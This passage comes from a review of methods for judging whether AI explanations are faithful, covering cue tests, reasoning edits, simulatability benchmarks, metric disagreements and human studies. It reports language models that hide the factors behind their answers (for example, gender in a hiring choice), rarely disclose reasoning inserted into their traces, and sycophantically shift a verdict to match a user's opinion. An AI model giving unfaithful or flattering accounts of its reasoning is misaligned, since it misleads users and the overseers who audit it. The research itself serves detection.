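The test can also reward a mention that explains nothing. Suppose a loan application includes a branch manager's note recommending refusal, and the model gives the note as its reason every time it refuses. It will get a perfect score even if it would have refused many of these applicants without the note, because step 3 discards those cases. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials under normal conditions and in 100% under a condition labelled "explicit", where a mention therefore could not help identify which hints mattered.

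### Reasoning that carries the cue without naming it

Reasoning can also pass on a cue's influence without mentioning it. Suppose the manager's note leads the model to write "the savings are too low", and this sentence then leads it to refuse. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two routes by which a hint can change an answer:

direct effect = E[ p(x_h, c) − p(x, c) ]

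indirect effect = E[ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ].

Here x is the question, x_h is the question with the hint, c and c_h are the reasoning the model wrote for each, and p is the probability of the hinted answer. For example, suppose the probability of refusal is 0.2 without the note, 0.3 if we add the note but keep the original reasoning, and 0.7 if we leave out the note but insert the reasoning the model wrote with the note. The direct effect is 0.1 and the indirect effect is 0.5, so most of the note's influence goes through the reasoning.

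In tests of three small models with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero on every task, although the reasoning did not acknowledge the professor. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They also had each model answer the same question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With two other kinds of hint, extra attempts barely made these small models more likely to mention the hint.

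The 90% figure offers limited reassurance because a user normally reads only one explanation. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would still do so 89% of the time. In the loan example, "the savings are too low" did lead to the refusal, but the model would probably have approved an applicant with the same savings if the note had been absent. An applicant who saved more because of this explanation could be wasting their time.

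### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A cue test covers only the cue the researcher inserted. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead tested the concepts already in a question. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

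The method gives each concept two numbers. One is its causal effect, which is the average difference between the model's answers to the changed question and to the original:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q),

where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer after and before the change. For the nurses this is 0.7 log(0.7/0.26) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.74), or about 0.42. The other number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender is zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question.

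GPT-4o identified the concepts and wrote the changed questions, and each model answered every question 50 times. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model has to choose which man is incompetent or answer that this cannot be determined.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
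| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's score is −0.34 because its explanations always cited something that had little effect on its answers and never cited what affected them most. It usually answered that it could not tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who had asked for help, so ambiguity was not the whole reason for its usual answer.

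GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question although it almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect. The correlation can therefore be high even when explanations omit an important factor. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. An explanation that said being a man had helped a candidate, when it had actually hurt, would still get credit for citing gender.

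On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals overlap widely (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00), so this ranking is uncertain. The pattern of omissions is more informative, and Matton and colleagues consider it at least as important as the score.

### Editing the reasoning

For a chain of thought, researchers can also change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in 2023:

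| Test | Change to the reasoning | A faithful chain of thought should |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it short | change the answer |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error and let the model continue | change the answer |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with dots | change the answer |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | leave the answer the same |

Suppose the loan model writes "15 + 3 = 18, which is below 20, so refuse." A researcher changes 18 to 28. If the model now approves the loan, it was using the written sum. But a capable model may correct the error and still refuse. The test would then count an accurate explanation as unfaithful.

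The opposite mistake is to pass reasoning that omits the real cause. In the manager's note example, replacing "the savings are too low" with dots could easily change the answer, and the reasoning would then pass even though it leaves out the note. These tests show whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text names the right cause. When Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler test to reasoning that had failed the cue test, more than 20% passed in many settings, and as many as 60% in one.

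How much a model relies on its reasoning also depends on the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even when the model would have given the same answer without the cue.

A model can also use its reasoning and then give a different account of it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned them when asked. Qwen3-235B disclosed the most extreme insertions only 17.9% of the time.

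### Predicting behaviour in new cases

An explanation that correctly identifies what caused an answer should help someone predict what the model will do when that cause changes. The simulatability experiments described earlier tested this with people. A language model can take their place, predicting each answer once with the explanation and once without it, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

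*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind built around the survival game Crafter. Here the language model explains another system, a trained player. One player seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. An evaluator reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each stating a change to the game and the action the player would then take. The researchers make the change, run the player and count the correct predictions.

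| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing claims on the player | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Every language model's explanations were nearly perfectly fluent, so fluency didn't help identify which ones were right. Only testing the claims made a large difference. But the winning method had an advantage because it tested claims the same way the benchmark scores them, by editing the game and running the player. The predictions also come from the explanation's own claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may be easier to get right than one that describes a complicated strategy.

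Background knowledge can also raise the score. In a test on data about reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier wrote explanations that scored 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Kim and colleagues then removed the number of prior crimes from the data and retrained the classifier. The score fell to 0.54, which suggests the earlier explanations described what usually predicts reoffending rather than how this classifier behaved.

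### Whether the metrics recognise a faithful explanation

To check the metrics, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates pairs of such explanations by editing the facts stored in a model. In one version of the model, Rihanna is stored as a researcher, and in another as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

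The researchers gave each metric both explanations for the same model and counted how often it scored the faithful one higher. A metric that gave random scores would manage this half the time. They tested the four edits to reasoning and three other metrics:

- **Counterfactual edits** insert a random word and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word.
- **Simulatability** measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.
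- **CC-SHAP** uses Shapley values to compare the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
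| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No metric did significantly better than chance on every task with both models, and none did so on the multi-step questions. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, with significant results in five of eight tests. On one task, the filler test identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% of the time for the other.

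The scores near zero make these metrics look worse than they are. Counterfactual edits and simulatability give coarse scores, so the two explanations in a pair probably often tied, and a tie counted as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava made the early answering score coarser too, by recording only pass or fail, its result on facts fell from 0.75 to 0.03.

The known answers are also reliable only if the edits worked. If an edit worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true for the factual questions but less than half the time for the analogies, so CC-SHAP's 0.94 on the analogies means little. In the main experiments, the researchers also wrote the explanations to fit the edits rather than using the models' own.

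### Disagreement between the tests

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) instead tested metrics against reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It scored each metric by how often it ranked a random unfaithful example as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so chance is 0.5. Checking only whether the model's answer was wrong scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric. Among examples with wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance.

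A language model acting as judge did better, at 0.782 overall. But people cannot see why a model gave an answer, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, so the labels may partly reflect plausibility. The judge may have scored well because it finds the same explanations convincing as people do.

Other researchers check one proxy against another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares its new metrics with how often two models mention cues. One metric ranked the models in the opposite order from the cue test. Because the correct ranking is unknown, the fault could be in either the new metric or the cue test.

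Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether improving one faithfulness score improves the others. They had a model write several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one metric and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Among the four tests that edit reasoning, training on one raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases. Training on the mistakes test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because the mistakes test rewards models for reacting to changes in the reasoning, while the paraphrasing test rewards them for not reacting.

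Training on a different kind of test improved the other scores more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases. This test changes the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues recommend the test as a training target, but they do not claim that any of the metrics is valid.

### Training models to pass

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models to write reasoning that another model could use to predict their answers. If the prediction failed, the model rewrote its reasoning until the prediction succeeded. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it called the act inconsiderate,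 then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor could detect from the model's reasoning rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not just learned to cite every cue as an influence. But the improvement was narrow. For cues against an answer rather than for one, the monitor's combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. Predictions for more general changes to the questions improved by about two percentage points, and training on cues did not help with these. The models seem to have learned to report certain kinds of influence, but not to explain their answers in general.

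Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a feature attribution method to choose their training targets. They erased each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, then trained the model to name that word as its reason. To test the trained model, they erased the word it named and checked whether its answer changed. On one set of messages, a small model's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

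The training target and the test both assume that erasing a word shows how much it mattered. This assumption fails when words are redundant. In the earlier review that contained both "superb" and "wonderful", neither word would pass the test as a reason. Even the training targets passed only 34% of the time. The result is more convincing for a second style of explanation, in which the model edits a text so that its own answer should change. Running the model once on the edited text shows whether the answer does change, and a larger model's success rate rose from 30% to 60%.

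*Self-CTRL* (2026) also uses prediction as a training target. Its example of a useful explanation is a model's statement that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement were true, an auditor could use it to predict exactly which requests the model would refuse.

Such training can appear to work or fail depending on who makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations from trained models on five evaluators. The explanations helped the weaker evaluators but made the stronger ones less accurate than they were with no explanation. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, many of which were wrong.

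## Whether the three kinds of evaluation agree

Most studies of explanations use only one kind of evaluation. A few apply two kinds to the same explanations, or compare two tests of the same kind, and the results often conflict. This may be because one of the tests is faulty or because they measure different things.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

Evaluation matters more because explanation methods can give different answers. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

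The researchers then compared six attribution methods. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some cases, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

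Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

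Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations, which is what an evaluation metric is supposed to provide. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

### Metrics against metrics

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 360 metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Some groups measure how simple an explanation is and others how faithful it is, so nobody should expect all the metrics to agree. Disagreement between metrics for the same property is a bigger problem.

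Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, give an example. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained its answers with three methods and scored the explanations with metrics that are all meant to measure faithfulness. Depending on the metric, plain gradients came either first or last. Similarly, the M4 benchmark found that popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another, according to Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*

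Hedström and colleagues argue that without correct explanations, nobody can check whether a metric measures faithfulness. They therefore test whether it is reliable, in two ways:

- **Resilience to noise:** the score should barely change after a small change to the image or the network that leaves the prediction the same.
- **Reactivity to disruption:** the score should change clearly after a change large enough to disrupt the prediction.

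A metric that fails either test is hard to trust, but one that passes both may still measure the wrong thing. Many metrics fail at least one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* cites four studies that tested existing metrics and reports that all four found many of them unreliable.

A stricter test uses explanations whose quality is already known. Zaman and Srivastava built pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, and none of the metrics they tried did better than chance on every task.

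### Known answers against known answers

Tests with a planted answer can also contradict each other. Akhavan Rahnama trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, on data generated from the rule 2x₀ − x₁. He then compared four scores that researchers have used as the reference for judging explanations:

- the slope of the rule that generated the data
- the model's weights
- the change in the model's output when the average replaces a feature's value
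- each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

Of the four references, only the first two are the same for every case. x₁ had no importance under the third in most cases, although both the rule and the model use it. An explanation could therefore pass or fail depending on which reference the researcher chose, even though the model is simple enough to write on one line.

The same problem affects larger benchmarks. Generated counterfactuals ranked first on CEBaB but near the bottom on LIBERTy, and the two benchmarks define a concept's effect differently.

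### Metrics against people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether metrics can predict how much a heatmap helps people. In the study, 320 lay people saw photographs with an image classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar training images.

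For two heatmap methods, the researchers compared people's accuracy on each image with three common metrics. The highest correlation was 0.22, for the GradCAM method on photographs of varied objects, so the metric accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For the other method, and for both methods on photographs of dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These results are weak evidence on whether faithful heatmaps help people, because all three metrics measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object. That is closer to a test of plausibility. The correlations may also be too low, since as few as two people judged each combination of image and explanation, so accuracy on a single image was partly luck. People's performance may also have depended little on the heatmaps, because on the varied photographs they did about as well with heatmaps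 from a program that did not use the classifier and only marked the most noticeable object.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a metric that does aim at faithfulness, the deletion score. They recruited 1,150 people, each of whom saw explanations of one kind. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. There were three tasks:

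- **Huskies and wolves:** the model relied on the background, and people had to notice.
- **Leaves:** the model told two plant families apart by details that most people would not know.
- **Foxes:** the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table gives people's accuracy relative to a group without explanations, so 1.34 means about 34% more correct answers. Bold marks accuracy significantly higher than that group's.

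| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The deletion score did not predict which methods would help. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores, and Colin and colleagues suggest that too much focus on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. Six methods are too few to support that suggestion, because a correlation within one task would have to be above about 0.8 or below about -0.8 to be statistically significant.

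The human results also varied by task. Plain gradients tied for last on huskies and wolves and for first on leaves, so a metric that ranked the methods in the same order everywhere could not have matched both. Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image affected the model's answer but not which features of those parts mattered. If two kinds of fox have similar ears, even a perfectly faithful heatmap that marks the ears doesn't help people predict the model's answer.

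Liedeker and colleagues compared seven metrics for counterfactual explanations, including the number of features changed and the size of the change, with ratings from 167 people. Participants saw changed versions of records about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They also rated whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. The metrics generally correlated weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining several metrics did not reliably predict the ratings any better.

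The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 but not a modest one. One method generated all of them, and their average ratings were close together, which left little variation for a metric to predict. The result is still a good reason not to report a sparsity score as a measure of what people think of an explanation. It doesn't show that the metrics fail to measure sparsity or proximity, or that the explanations people liked were more useful.

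Kenny and colleagues tested language models as stand-ins for human participants. Across 14 models and five tasks, the average rank correlation with human results was 0.65. This figure isn't comparable with Nguyen and colleagues' 0.22, because it mostly compares average results for a few types of explanation, while theirs compares results for single images.

### People against people

Tests with people can also conflict. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used the same 24 meal pictures in two experiments. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted whether an AI would say a meal contained more than a certain share of fat. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

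The AI was simulated and gave the wrong answer for a quarter of the meals. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by, simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, decision task | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy, simplified task | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy, decision task, AI right | 78% | 81% |
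| Accuracy, decision task, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Hase and Bansal similarly found that students' ratings of explanations did not track how well the students predicted the model's behavior.

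Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in the simplified task but can ignore it and follow the AI when making a decision. When they asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

The conflict is clearer for preferences than for accuracy. Neither the simplified task nor the decision task overall showed a difference in accuracy between the two explanations. But the decision task showed a difference when the AI was wrong, which did not show up in the simplified task. How much that difference matters depends on how often the AI is right. When its advice is right 75% of the time, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredients.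 If people behaved the same way with a better AI, ingredients would give higher accuracy once the AI was right more than 83% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues' results for dogs show that changing the mix of cases can reverse a conclusion. On a set that included many hard images and images altered to fool the classifier, people who saw similar training images scored 57.2%, significantly worse than the 61.7% of people who saw only the classifier's confidence. On unaltered images, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people who saw similar training images scored highest, at 82.9%.

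### Comparisons that nobody seems to have made

No study appears to have ranked several explanation methods against a planted answer and then measured whether the best-ranked ones help people most in a real task. Researchers therefore do not know whether methods that score higher on a benchmark such as FunnyBirds or LIBERTy help people make better decisions.

Some studies come close to testing whether the three kinds of evaluation agree. Baer and colleagues tested people with heatmaps of known accuracy, but the researchers made the heatmaps themselves and measured how well people predicted a simulated AI. The two least accurate heatmaps worked about equally well, so a better benchmark score may not always help people. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and asked people whether to use them. This is a realistic decision, but the study compared only three kinds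 of explanation and did not test whether more accurate explanations led to better decisions. Colin and colleagues describe another study that planted biases in a model and found that neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify them. However, that study used the planted biases to score the participants, not the explanations.

Research on internal mechanisms has a similar gap. Researchers have compared circuit scores with each other and with circuits they built, but apparently not with how well engineers can repair a model when given the circuit. AuditBench and Pando do combine a planted answer with a practical investigation, but the investigator is a language model.

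### When both measures can be right

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that metrics often conflict because "faithful" leaves several choices open. They write many faithfulness metrics in one form:

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ].

Here ω is a comparison between the original input and a changed one, ℓ scores how well the model's response fits the explanation, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging them. Two metrics can differ in any of these parts. For example, sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words while comprehensiveness removes them, so they make different comparisons and can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish such choices from errors in measuring an already fixed target.

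A small example shows how to tell the two apart. Suppose a researcher tests three explanation methods on the earlier loan scorer, f = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings, which ignores postcode. One northern applicant has an income of 42 and savings of 20, so the score is 21 + 6 = 27. The averages are 40 and 10. The methods rank the features:

- **Method A** measures the effect of setting each feature to zero: income, savings, postcode.
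- **Method B** measures the effect of setting each feature to its average: savings, income, postcode.
- **Method C** measures how well each feature predicts the score across all applicants: postcode, income, savings.

The planted answer is each feature's share of the score, which is 21 for income, 6 for savings and 0 for postcode. The deletion score replaces features with their averages in the order each method gives. In the user task, people predict the scorer's decisions for ordinary applicants. The accuracy figures for this task are invented.

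| Method | Rank correlation with the planted answer (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Correct predictions by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 24.7 | 70% |
| B | 0.5 | 24.0 | 65% |
| C | −0.5 | 26.0 | 80% |

A ranks first against the planted answer, but B ranks first on the deletion test. To find out why, the researcher can repeat the deletion test with zero as the baseline. The areas become 6.5 for A, 11.5 for B and 15.5 for C, the same order as the planted answer. The two tests disagreed because of the baseline, and neither measure was wrong. A correctly identifies what makes up this applicant's score, while B correctly identifies what sets this applicant apart from the average one.

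Suppose the scorer is instead a neural network trained to imitate the formula on incomes between 20 and 60, so that its training data contains nothing like an income of zero. If the network scores this applicant 22 with no income, when the formula gives 6, the deletion score will again put B ahead of A, even with zero as the baseline. Both tests are now meant to measure the same thing, so one of them is wrong. To find out which, the researcher can compare the network with the formula on realistic applicants, varying income, savings and postcode separately. If the two match, the planted answer still describes how the network treats such people, and the deletion score is wrong. If they don't, the network has not learned the formula, and the planted answer is the wrong standard.

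Method C comes last on both tests that don't involve people, because changing the postcode never changes the score. The user task is also sound, but it includes only ordinary applicants, so people can do well just by remembering "north", as they could with the false explanation in the earlier loan example.

The same reasoning applies to other combinations of results:

| Planted answer | Deletion score | User task | What the researcher may conclude |
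|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The method measures the planted quantity on this model, and people can use the result for this task. |
| Good | Good | Poor | The explanation is probably correct, but people cannot use it or do not need it, or the study was too small. |
| Good | Poor | Either | The tests use different baselines, or the model responded oddly to the edited inputs. |
| Poor | Good | Either | The tests use different baselines, the model did not learn the planted rule, or the deletion score shares a weakness with the method. |
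| Poor | Poor | Good | The explanation may help through a correlated clue, or by persuading people to follow a good model. |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Nothing supports the method here, although it may correctly measure some other quantity. |

When two measures have different targets, the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for, and more data will not settle it. American lenders, for example, must notify refused applicants of the "principal reasons" for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, and found that the purpose of the notice and the rules for its content justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open. If methods A and B conflicted in the same way over a refused applicant, the baseline would decide whether income or savings came first on the notice.
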